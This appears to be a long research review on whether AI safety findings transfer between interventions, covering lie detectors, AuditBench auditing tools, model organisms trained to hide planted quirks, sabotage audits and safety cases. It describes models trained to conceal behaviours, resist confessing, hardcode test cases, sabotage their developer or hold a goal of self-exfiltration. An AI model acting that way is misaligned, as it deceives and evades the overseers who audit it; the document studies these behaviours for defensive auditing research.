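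The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector failed on both trained and prompted denials about the user's gender, so the kind of lie is enough to explain their failure. For the Did-You-Lie probe, it seems to matter whether the lying was trained or prompted. But training doesn't always break a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured the rate of undetected lies after preference learning with a probe from the original model and with one retrained on the finetuned model's activations, and the rates were the same within error. This may be because their training was limited in how far it could change the model.

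Much of the rest looks like a problem of training data, because the combined probe of Ying and colleagues recovered what narrower probes had missed. But none of their data came from models finetuned to lie. Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on many different model organisms. Researchers could compare such a detector with one trained on equally varied prompted lies, testing both on organisms that neither had seen. If the first did better, detectors would need examples of trained lying. If the two did equally well, developers could keep using prompted lies, as long as they collected enough kinds.

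## Auditing tools tested on models trained in different ways

A lie detector is built to detect one kind of misconduct, but a developer may not know in advance what is wrong with a model. In an alignment audit, an investigator looks for any hidden or unwanted behaviour. To test auditing tools, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, give an investigator some of the tools, and score whether the investigator names the behaviour. As with lie detectors, the result can depend on how the researchers trained the model.

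### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for such tests from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each model plays an invented assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or making up citations about AI safety. The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the target model and in most runs has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to make ten guesses, and a judge model checks whether any matches the planted behaviour. Each tool gets 16 runs on each model.

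These are the main tools in this area of research:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | Turns activations from an earlier layer directly into words, using the step the model normally applies after its last layer |
| Activation oracle | A language model that answers questions about another model's activations in plain English |
| Steering on activation differences | Adds the average difference between the finetuned and original models' activations, to exaggerate what finetuning changed |
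| Scaffolded prompting | A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the investigator the replies |

Scaffolded prompting in AuditBench is a black-box tool, because it only sends the model text and collects the output. It has three forms, in which the helper writes the beginning of the model's reply, makes the model write the user's next message, or gives it plain text to continue without chat formatting (text completion). The other tools are white-box, meaning they read or change the model's activations. They include the logit lens, activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and two steering vectors, one for honesty and one for confession.

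Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training a LoRA adapter of rank 64 on one of two kinds of data. Half of the models were trained on 6,000 chat transcripts, 3,000 showing the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other half were trained by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on 40,000 documents that described PRISM-4 showing the behaviour in tests. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained a second adapter to prevent this and added its weights to those of the first. One version of the second adapter used supervised finetuning on conversations in which the model did not reveal the behaviour. The other used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also trains on examples of what to avoid, in this case confessions. Each of the four combinations has 14 models, one for each behaviour.

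An investigator that could only chat named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The white-box tools changed its success rate as follows, averaged over the five tools:

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Supervised | Less than 1 point (34.4% against 33.5%) |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
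| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

White-box tools helped on document-trained models with supervised concealment, but made no difference or did slight harm on the other three combinations. A researcher who had tested only the first combination would have concluded that the tools help in general.

Scaffolded text completion was far more successful on the document-trained models, reaching 86.6% with supervised concealment and 82.6% with KTO. Its average over all 56 models was 58.0%, which implies about 31% on the transcript-trained models. The gap is probably because text completion recreates the format of the training documents. A model trained on thousands of reports about PRISM-4's flaws readily writes another, but a model trained on chats has no such reports to reproduce. A model that developed a flaw in ordinary training probably wouldn't have seen reports about it either.

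The rank of the intervention can't explain the difference between documents and transcripts, because the adapter that planted the behaviour had rank 64 in both cases. The adapters that train the models not to confess may differ in rank. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) reports that the versions of these models built on Qwen3-14B use rank 64 for supervised finetuning and rank 128 for KTO. But within each kind of concealment, the variation comes from the data, so two interventions can have nearly the same geometry and still need different auditing tools. The match is not perfect, because geometry also includes size, and the document-trained models may have changed more. With eight examples per step, one pass through the data took 5,000 steps for the documents and 750 for the transcripts.

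Some of the differences between tools are also less certain than they seem, because each combination has only 14 models and a single behaviour can shift a tool's average considerably. For example, one document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 14 of 16 with activation oracles, and that model alone raises the oracles' average by almost 6 points. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned the tools only on models with supervised concealment, which may partly explain why the tools did worse on KTO models.

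A tool may also score low mainly because the investigator used it poorly or not at all. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for text completion, in two thirds of runs it didn't use the tool at all. In another case, the model being audited secretly hardcoded test cases. Sparse autoencoders pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

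The KTO models originally also had an accidental flaw. In 11.2% of their training pairs, a user's message stood where the assistant's reply should have been, so the models learned to write the user's next message themselves. The worst model did this in 66.3% of its responses on a small test, which shows how easily training can introduce behaviour unrelated to what was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The rates above come from the retrained models.

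### Readable traces of narrow finetuning

Document-trained models may be easier to read partly because all their training data is about one subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested this idea on 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of them trained by SDF. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the finetuning data, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. These averages revealed the subject of the finetuning data. When the researchers added such a difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about cakes, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about baking.

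An investigator based on GPT-5 identified the broad subject of the finetuning for 91% of the models when it had these results and could send up to five prompts. Without the results, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The explanation is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by shifting its activations towards cakes whatever the text is about. To check this, the researchers replaced the component of three small models' activations along the average difference with the original model's component. All three then predicted the finetuning data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. In the third, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than when the replacement was made along unrelated directions.

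Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. An auditing tool that relies on these traces could therefore do very well on narrowly finetuned models but fail on a behaviour that arose in chat training.

The proposed remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. When the data contained one ordinary text for every synthetic document, the investigator could no longer reliably identify more than the broad subject. But mixing also weakened the implanted facts, most clearly in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. AuditBench's transcripts were already mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations, while Sheshadri and colleagues describe no such mixture for their documents. This could explain part of the difference between the two kinds of model.

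### Matching the strength of the behaviour

To compare training methods fairly, a researcher also has to control how strongly each model shows its behaviour. Suppose a document-trained model flatters the user in 90% of its replies and a transcript-trained model in only 40%. An investigator using any tool will probably find the flattery more often in the document-trained model, even if both models store the behaviour in an equally readable form.

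Sheshadri and colleagues measured each AuditBench model's behaviour in 50 scenarios and checked that it was stronger than in the original Llama model, but they did not adjust the training to make the behaviours equally strong across models. Unequal strength does little harm when comparing tools, which was their main purpose, because every tool is tested on the same models. It is a problem when comparing training methods. The strengths do seem uneven. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models, and only 7 showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original model did.

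Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did match the strengths. They trained 61 models from two small base models of about 1 billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters.

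The researchers used seven training methods. Three finetune a finished model, one on transcripts, one on synthetic documents, and one on preference pairs with DPO. Three more do the same with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. The researchers added the quirk to the preference data from OLMo's post-training and repeated that stage, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else it normally learns at that stage.

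To match the models, Szablewski and colleagues measured how often each one showed its quirk on a fixed set of prompts that should trigger it. They then adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a quirk appeared at about the same rate. On new prompts, nearly all versions were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. The quirks also had to stay rare on unrelated prompts, where they appeared in 0.14% of replies on average. An investigator with no special tools then read ordinary replies from each model. It could often guess the submarine quirk in OLMo models trained on documents, so the main results exclude the document-trained submarine models.

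Large differences in readability remained. The training methods ranked differently from one quirk to another, and sometimes between the two base models. Activation oracles and steering ranked the methods similarly in OLMo and Gemma for the preference for Italian food, but clearly differently for the cake facts. These differences are probably not due to chance in training, because retraining the OLMo cake models on the same data in two other orders changed the scores very little. However, the cake facts were hard to read in most versions, which left the scores less room to vary.

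Integrated DPO came closest to a consistent result. The integrated model was the hardest or second hardest to read with both activation oracles and steering on activation differences, for nearly every quirk and both base models. The logit lens gave a different result for the Italian food quirk, so even this pattern depends on the tool.

The source of the data also mattered. Szablewski and colleagues replaced the submarine data with newly generated synthetic data and matched the strength again. The quirk became harder to read, although the behaviour and the training methods were the same.

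Mixing in unrelated data had inconsistent effects, whereas the earlier study of finetuning traces suggests a reliable one. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing made the quirk much harder to identify in two, much easier in two, and little different in four. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that mixing weakened the implanted facts in the earlier study, and a weaker behaviour is harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues held the strength constant, which excludes that effect. The two studies also used different models and partly different tools, so this explanation is only a guess.

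The quirks were hardest to identify in models that had learned them from another model. In this procedure, called distillation, a model with a quirk (the teacher) writes replies, and the researchers finetune a clean model (the student) on those replies. Teacher and student always came from different base models. Using activation oracles, the investigator identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models of the same architecture.

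| Teacher's training | Quirk identified in its students |
|---|---|
| DPO | 5.6% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| Transcripts | 28.9% |

All the students learned by supervised finetuning on transcripts, so the training objective can't explain why students of DPO teachers were so much harder for the tools to read. The difference must come from what the teachers wrote. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style, which leaves traces the tools can detect. A student learns instead from the teacher's replies, in which the quirk appears within the teacher's ordinary way of writing.

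### Damage to general ability

Two models can show a quirk equally often and still differ greatly in how well they work otherwise. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang and colleagues compare two of the cake models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection. Both showed the quirk about 71% of the time, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation while the other answered normally. The logit lens showed more words related to the quirk in the model that answered normally.

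This pattern also held across 19 of the OLMo models. The logit lens tended to work better on models that scored higher on a general knowledge test (a correlation of 0.76) and on those that were better at ordinary chat (0.61). Training methods may therefore produce such different auditing results partly because some damage the model more than others.

Wang and colleagues also examined 80 small models that other researchers had finetuned to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to answer only "yes" or "no", and they could give no reason when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained each model on the same rule with DPO, which restored much of the lost ability. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had improved most. This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated models, because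 each model was compared with a new version of itself. But switching to DPO changed more than the amount of damage, so the comparison doesn't prove that damage caused the logit lens's weaker results on the original models.

The results of Wang and colleagues' third experiment were more complicated. Damage to a model was related to how readable its bias was, but not always in the same direction. They trained models from Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases in medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They audited the 163 models that showed their bias often enough. For the race bias, the Jacobian lens, a refined version of the logit lens, revealed more in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, it revealed less in models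 that had kept more of their chat quality (−0.40). Wang and colleagues describe the relationship between damage and readability only as a correlation.

Their advice on data mixing conflicts with the advice in the study of finetuning traces. The medical models had almost no readable traces even without mixing, so there was almost nothing for mixing to remove. In all six comparisons, mixing in chat data also made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, because the models picked up habits from the chat data, such as writing in bullet points. Whether mixing is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the model has traces without it, which a builder can check.

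They also recommend using DPO instead of supervised finetuning, and scaling down the LoRA update after training. In one model with the age bias, reducing the update to 80% of its size left the bias as strong as before and restored some of the lost ability. At 60%, the bias became too weak for the model to be a useful test.

### Auditing tools that learn from other finetuned models

If an auditing tool's success depends on how the target model was trained, one response is to train the tool on many different targets. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) finetuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes each model describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new model finetuned from the same original model.

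The adapter worked on some models trained very differently from those it was trained on. The investigator succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool. These figures come from an earlier version of the benchmark. Scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0% in the corrected version, so it is unclear whether the adapter would still come first. The adapter also got models to reveal that they had learned to answer encrypted harmful requests. It did so at least once for seven of nine ciphers, although its training included no ciphers.

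This is a partial exception to the pattern of poor transfer, but the adapter also causes false alarms. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained to report, the adapter tends to make it claim one anyway. An investigator who knows that something is wrong can sort through these claims, but they are much less useful to a developer who doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

Boëlle and colleagues tested how well such an adapter works on models that differ in various ways from those it was trained on. In one experiment, they trained adapters on rank-64 finetunes of Gemma 3 1B and asked what task other finetunes had learned. The rank of these other finetunes made almost no difference to the quality of the descriptions, which a judge graded from 1 to 5. The average grade was 4.53 for rank 1, 4.62 for rank 16 and 4.60 for rank 64.

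Changing the training data and objective made much more difference. On the Qwen versions of the AuditBench models, an adapter trained in the usual way hardly helped with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and then been trained with KTO not to confess it. Judging from Boëlle and colleagues' figures, it correctly described the behaviour in about 8% of answers for these models, compared with about 17% for transcript-trained models with KTO. They also trained the adapter on averages of pairs of finetuned models, which adds variety with little extra compute. This raised the rate by 7.3 percentage points for the transcript-trained models but only 0.4 points for the document-trained ones.

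The two experiments used different base models, and the rank experiment was an easier test because the adapter had seen descriptions of its tasks in training. Even so, the results suggest that an auditing tool's performance depends much less on matching a finetune's rank than on matching its training method and data. They also reverse AuditBench's ranking of difficulty. Document-trained models with KTO were among the easiest for scaffolded text completion on Llama but the hardest for these adapters on Qwen, so it makes little sense to call a training method hard or easy to audit without naming the tool.

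### Planted behaviours and ordinary training

Researchers can show that an audit catches a particular kind of problem by training models to have that problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic performs on its models before release, using three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and two harmless models. A human working with an automated investigator identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. This is reasonable evidence that the audit would catch open sabotage, although five models is a small sample. It is much weaker evidence that the audit would catch a model that conceals its sabotage.

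Researchers might treat artificial models as easy cases, assuming that a tool that fails on them will also fail on hidden behaviours that arise in ordinary training. The traces left by narrow finetuning support this assumption, as do the results for integrated and distilled models. However, a failure is less informative if clumsy training has damaged the artificial model.

Successes are harder to extend. In Szablewski and colleagues' tests, the best results generally came from comparing a finetuned model with its original. A developer auditing a new model can also compare it with earlier versions, but the differences will reflect everything the model has learned since then. The study of finetuning traces made a similar comparison between finetuned chat models and versions from before chat training, and the investigator still found the planted subject. However, the narrow finetuning came last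 and dominated the difference, which may not be true of a habit that develops gradually alongside many others.

The scoring also gives an investigator no credit for reporting a real problem that nobody planted, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had. The success rates therefore measure how often an investigator finds one particular behaviour, not how good it is at finding whatever is wrong.

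The evidence on training methods also comes from two collections of models with different weaknesses. Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the behaviours across their models, but the models are very small, have harmless quirks and were not trained to resist questioning. AuditBench's models are large and resist confessing, but their behaviours are not matched in strength, and all of them acquired those behaviours through separate finetuning. A better test of tools meant for real audits would plant AuditBench's behaviours in a large model during its normal post-training, match their strength to that in finetuned and distilled versions, and train all the versions in the same way not to confess.

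## Common patterns and criteria for carrying a safety conclusion across

In each of the nine cases, researchers could check whether a finding about one intervention also held for another.

| Case | Source | Target | Kind of finding | Held fixed | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and weight updates | Steering | Finetuning | Size of an effect | Model and task | Exactly for a few pairs, otherwise only on average |
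| Causal tracing as a guide to editing | Restoring activations | ROME-style edit | Mechanism | Model and facts | For the rough region, but not fact by fact |
| Implanted false facts | Prompting or direct editing | SDF | An effect can occur | Model and facts | Prompting matched SDF on indirect tasks but not under pressure, and direct editing mostly failed |
| Steering past refusals | Steering | Prompting | An effect can occur, and its mechanism | Model and requests | The behaviour did in three of four models, but the internal state did not |
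| Emergent misalignment by training method | LoRA | Full finetuning | Size of an effect | Model, data, prompt format and number of steps | Nearly for bad medical advice, hardly for insecure code |
| Emergent misalignment by steering | Finetuning | Steering | An effect can occur, and its size | Model, and the data behind the vectors | The effect did, but its size did not |
| Safeguards against tampering | Prompts | Finetuning | A safeguard holds | Model, safeguard and questions | No, although the reverse mostly held |
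| Lie detectors | Prompted lying | Trained lying | A tool works | Base model and detector design | Only partly |
| Auditing tools | One training method | Another training method | A tool works | Base model and behaviour, and in one study its strength | Often not |

The table can't show how often such assumptions fail in general, because its cases are not a random sample. Researchers are probably more likely to compare two interventions when they suspect a difference.

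### Which findings carried over

Findings that an effect can occur carried over best. For example, narrow interventions caused broad misalignment whether they used LoRA, full finetuning or steering vectors optimized on a single example. Findings that a safeguard holds carried over much less well. Representation rerouting withstood searches for prompts that would break it almost perfectly, but finetuning recovered nearly all of the hazardous knowledge it had suppressed.

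Nancy Cartwright's notion of a causal capacity, from the philosophy of science, helps to explain the difference. *When randomization is not enough* applies it to trials of heart drugs that reached conflicting results. On this view, a drug has a stable potential to produce an effect, but whether it does depends on its surroundings, just as a seed needs fertile soil to become a tree. One positive result is enough to show that the capacity exists, but a negative result shows only that it did not appear in the surroundings tested.

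Validations of auditing tools were also fragile, but for a different reason. Emergent misalignment depended on the form of the weight update, since LoRA and full finetuning on identical insecure code gave different results. For auditing tools, the training data usually mattered more. An adapter that makes models describe their own behaviour worked about equally well on finetunes of rank 1 and rank 64, but its success varied greatly between models trained on documents and models trained on transcripts. No single feature of an intervention therefore predicts whether a finding will carry over.

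Making a change during training instead of afterward can even reverse its effect. Subtracting a persona direction from a finished model weakens the corresponding trait, but subtracting it while the model trained on bad medical advice made the final model more misaligned.

Averages hid failures in several cases. Tracing effects and editing success peaked at similar layers when averaged over many facts, but tracing a particular fact was almost no help in editing it. TAR had a good average over 26 finetuning attacks, but 24 of them changed every weight, like all the attacks used in its training. Anyone checking a safeguard for weak points should look at the worst results as well as the average.

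### Transfer by default or a test for each intervention

One general position is that findings should carry over unless there is evidence against it, because different interventions act on the same structures inside the model. Xu and colleagues write local finetuning, LoRA and steering in the common form

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + b + m₂Δb,

where W and b are a layer's weights and bias, and m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the changes. Local finetuning can change both W and b, LoRA changes W by a low-rank amount, and steering changes only b. Adila and colleagues similarly treat an activation update as a rank-1 LoRA update restricted to a single direction.

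Experiments also support this position. Constant vectors recovered at least 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning in six image models. Three components explained 89% of the variation in how 65 models fared in eleven attacks. A single probe trained on several kinds of falsehood did about as well on each kind as a probe specialized for it. Developers also need some default assumption because nobody can test every possible intervention.

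The common form gives less support for carrying a safety conclusion across than it seems to, because it can describe almost any change to a layer. Two interventions can share it and have little else in common. The formula also doesn't predict which ΔW a training run will produce, since that depends on the data, the objective and the optimizer. Shared directions also leave part of the behaviour unexplained. When Drake and Eberstadt ablated the persona direction of a misaligned medical model, about half of the misalignment remained.

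The opposing position is that each intervention needs its own test. Szablewski and colleagues found large differences in how readable a quirk was even after matching how often it appeared, and they advise against treating any single model's result as meaningful by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise found that auditing success varied greatly with the training technique. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that a single trial of people using AI is informative about one configuration and not about AI in general.

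This would make experiments nearly useless if taken literally, because every new training run is a new configuration. Some differences also matter very little. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models on the same data in a different order, the scores barely changed. Adding a constant steering vector at every token is exactly equivalent to changing a bias, regardless of any test results.

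The disagreement is mostly about how much of the target's behaviour depends on the shared structure, and whether the rest matters for the claim. Recovering 90% of the gain is a success for an image model that should write legible text, but a safeguard that still lets 10% of attacks through may be a disaster. Shared structure is therefore a good reason to look for an effect in the target, but it is weak evidence that the target is safe when the source seems to be.

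### External validity

Social scientists have studied this kind of inference for decades as external validity. In 1963, Campbell and Stanley asked which populations, settings, treatment variables and measurement variables an effect can be generalized to, as Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) recall in *External Validity*. An intervention on a language model is a treatment variable in this sense. Pearl and Bareinboim also mention research on predicting the effect of one version of a treatment from experiments with another, which is very close to the problem here.

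A single treatment name often covers several versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of starting breastfeeding. Mothers who start may stop within three months or continue, and some also give their babies other food. An estimated effect on the baby's weight at three months reflects some mix of these versions and may not apply where the mix is different. "Finetuning" covers at least as many versions, so a finding about its effects is incomplete without the method, data and amount of training.

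König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, study what happens when researchers replace an expensive treatment with a cheaper one. They define the effect of a treatment a on an outcome y as

τ(a) = E[y(a)] − E[y(∅)],

where y(a) is the outcome with the treatment, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and E is the average over random variation. An experiment with a proxy treatment a′ measures τ(a′) instead.

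How closely τ(a) and τ(a′) must agree depends on the finding. If y measures harm, carrying over the size of an effect requires τ(a) ≈ τ(a′). Carrying over the finding that harm can occur only requires τ(a) to be positive when τ(a′) is. Carrying over an upper limit on harm requires τ(a) to be no larger than τ(a′). In the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B, LoRA training on insecure code raised misalignment by 3.31 percentage points more than LoRA training on secure code did. Under full finetuning, the difference was 0.16 points. The LoRA result was a poor estimate of the effect under full finetuning, but would have served as an upper limit in that experiment.

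König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. Researchers often estimate how much private text a model would leak if that text had been in its pretraining data by finetuning the model on the text several times. Repetition increases memorization, whereas a model that sees a text once, early in pretraining, usually forgets it quickly. This method therefore overestimates the leak. The overestimate errs on the side of caution, but it can lead developers to sacrifice performance for protection they don't need.

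They count this as a threat to construct validity, meaning the experiment measures the wrong thing, and reserve external validity for whether an effect holds under another training recipe. The distinction is useful because adding more random seeds or prompts makes the estimate of τ(a′) more precise but brings it no closer to τ(a).

### Safety cases

Developers of frontier models have begun to borrow the safety case from other industries. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe enough in a particular use and setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace its formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They criticize safety cases for frontier AI for concentrating on tests at the time of deployment. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development,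 and that testing is only one part of the argument. They also think a safety case should remain in use until the system is retired.

If a developer's evidence comes from a different intervention, the argument needs a separate step showing that the evidence applies. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses this for testbeds, in which an evaluator trains models with known behaviour and checks whether developers can predict it. The paper considers testbeds practical to build but rates the resulting arguments as moderately strong at most, because they rely on "potentially fraught analogies" between the test models and real ones.

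They also suggest assigning probabilities to the claims in a safety case and combining them by the rule P(A and B) = P(A | B) P(B). Suppose a developer is 95% confident that a detector works on the test models and, given that it does, 70% confident that it also works on the deployed model. The probability that both claims hold is then 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. More tests on the same test models could raise this to 70% at most. Raising it further would take better evidence that results on the test models carry over to the deployed model.

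Cooney and colleagues sketch such an argument for lie detection. It might conclude that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of the developer's control. The evidence is the detector's miss rate on test models and assumptions about how that rate carries over. They identify weaknesses that more of the usual testing would not fix. The people who build the test models must show that the models hold the hidden belief, which is itself a form of lie detection, so the tests are biased towards beliefs that someone can already detect. A capable model may also recognize the test and lie less skilfully than it would in deployment. The training that produced the test models may also have put less pressure on them to evade detection than frontier training does.

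### Proposed criteria

Ostermann and colleagues compare prompting, finetuning and steering on eight functional criteria: reliability across repeated trials, generalization to new settings, specificity (few side effects), compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability with other changes, usability and reversibility. They rate each method on each criterion by whether published work commonly demonstrates the property, reports its absence as a limitation, or gives mixed evidence. They recommend changing weights for lasting, general changes, prompting for quick experiments, and steering for temporary or conditional changes.

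This helps a developer choose a method, but does little to show whether a finding about one method applies to another. Ostermann and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that methods with similar ratings can still differ substantially. They rate steering well for specificity, for example, but steering vectors meant only to control the format of answers have also weakened refusals.

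The following criteria for carrying over a safety conclusion are this reference's own proposal.

| Criterion | When it is needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name the kind of finding | Always | Almost none |
| Show an exact or measured equivalence | To carry over a size, or as a substitute for a measured ordering | None if algebra is enough, otherwise running both interventions on the same inputs |
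| Measure which intervention is stronger | To carry over a finding of safety without an equivalence | Many models and attacks, though others can reuse the results |
| Match the behaviour's strength and the training dose | To compare training methods, or tools across them | Repeated training runs |
| Vary data and objective separately from geometry | To attribute a difference to the geometry | At least four runs for two methods and two datasets |
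| Test the same internal cause in the target | For claims about mechanism | Little computation, but access to activations and a good candidate direction |
| Run a check in the target at a similar scale | Always, unless the equivalence is exact | At least one run of the target intervention, plus the tests |
| Recheck after further training | Whenever the weights change again | Repeating the main tests after each update |

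A thorough test of the target itself can replace the inference. The criteria are for cases where such a test is too expensive or the target covers more interventions than anyone could try.

The first step is to identify the kind of finding, because an experiment can be strong evidence for one kind and weak evidence for another. On AxBench, ReFT-r1's success established that steering along a single direction can introduce the concepts, but SSV's failure was poor evidence that such steering can't.

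An equivalence between two interventions has to hold for the inputs and strengths that the safety claim covers. In the experiments on converting LoRA adapters into vectors, some habits survived well in one model, but Mistral's analogies almost disappeared. The outcome also has to be measured the same way for both interventions. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated an earlier experiment on insecure code, the original scoring method gave a misalignment rate of 6.6% of coherent answers, or 4.8% of all answers. Their own method gave 4.0% of all answers. A difference of this size between two papers could come entirely from the scoring.

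Unequal strength can make one intervention look safer or easier to audit than another. Wang and colleagues examined eleven earlier projects that built model organisms. All eleven reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four fully reported a test of general knowledge, and none fully reported a test of general chat ability. Matching the rate of the behaviour is therefore not enough, because one of two equally biased models may have lost the ability to hold a conversation. Comparisons also need to account for the amount of training, since misalignment at LoRA rank 64 fell as the learning rate rose in the insecure-code experiments.

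SDF and AlphaEdit differed in both data and geometry, so SDF's better results can't show that finetuning implants deeper beliefs than direct editing. Data and geometry therefore need to be tested separately.

To test an internal cause, researchers remove or add it in the target. Drake and Eberstadt did both with persona directions and compared the results with those for random directions. Such controls matter because Makelov and colleagues found that a direction can change a model's answers through a pathway the model does not normally use. The test also requires a definition of "the same" cause. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways in which components can correspond: they can do the same job, develop at the same stage of training, sit in similar positions, interact with similar components, or occupy similar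 regions of weight or activation space.

Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, in models of four sizes with nine random seeds each. The heads developed at very similar times, usually after about a thousand training steps, but their positions varied considerably. Similarly, two finetuned models could each use a direction for the same purpose, but the two directions may not be interchangeable. The persona direction from the model trained on insecure code did not repair the model trained on bad medical advice, although the medical model's own direction partly repaired it.

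We can infer safety against a weaker attack from safety against a stronger one only if someone has measured which is stronger. Intuition is not a reliable way to rank attacks. For example, disturbing a model's internal vectors requires more access than prompting does, but it was a comparatively mild test of the larger models in TamperBench.

Even a well-supported inference should be checked in the target, since some conditions are easy to overlook. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) asks for similar precautions in judging external validity, including a representative sample of models, realistic conditions, several prompting strategies and tests of whether the model's awareness of being evaluated affects the results. Format can also matter. When Drake and Eberstadt trained and tested a LoRA model with its own chat format, 2.1% of its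 answers were misaligned, compared with 4.8% in the first run with plain text.

The check should use a model of similar size because some effects don't appear in smaller ones. LoRA's rank had a clear effect on misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but not in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Small models can still be useful. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. They add that experiments on small models alone can't establish that a prediction will hold at a larger scale, and that behaviour that emerges only above a certain size can't be studied in models below that size.

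Further training can change a safety conclusion even when the original intervention seems intact. In the experiments that edited models' weights to shorten their answers, finetuning returned one model fully to long answers while hardly changing the edit itself. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists finetuning, new tools around a model and a new deployment context among the changes that alter the model's risks. After a small update, a developer may not have to start again, but does have to compare the new version with the old one on the main tests.

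### Three invented claims

Suppose a company trains a LoRA adapter on a large collection of code. It takes a persona direction from the finetuned model, adds it to the original model, and finds no misalignment in 800 answers. It concludes that the adapter is safe to release.

This is a finding of absence, and the company has shown neither that the two methods are equivalent nor that steering is the more severe test. In a close counterexample, steering with Drake and Eberstadt's direction for insecure code produced no misaligned answers out of 800 in the instruct model, but LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code made 3.41% of that model's answers misaligned.

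The test would be incomplete even for the steered model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three conditions for inferring safety in deployment from a test: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and robustness beyond the particular test items. If the true rate of misaligned answers were 0.37%, the chance of seeing none in 800 independent answers would be (1 − 0.0037)⁸⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test with no misaligned answers therefore can't confidently rule out a rate of 3,700 per million. The standard questions might also miss the problem. One model trained on insecure code answered them almost normally, but gave misaligned answers 25% of the time when told to format its replies as a Python string.

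The company already has the adapter, so it can test it directly. The tests should include prompts that resemble the training data. If the company retrains, it should test each new adapter, because one of Drake and Eberstadt's four LoRA runs showed almost no misalignment while two exceeded 5%. If other developers then modify the released model, the company's conclusion may no longer hold. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers a possible regulatory trigger under which a modified model could come under the rules when the conditions assumed in its safety case no longer hold. However, someone has to evaluate the modified model to find out whether they do, and can do so only after the change.

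A second company finds that its model still can't answer dangerous biology questions after finetuning on biology text, and infers that no prompt will recover the knowledge either. This argument is much better, because Che and colleagues found that finetuning recovered at least as much as prompts did in nearly all of their 65 models.

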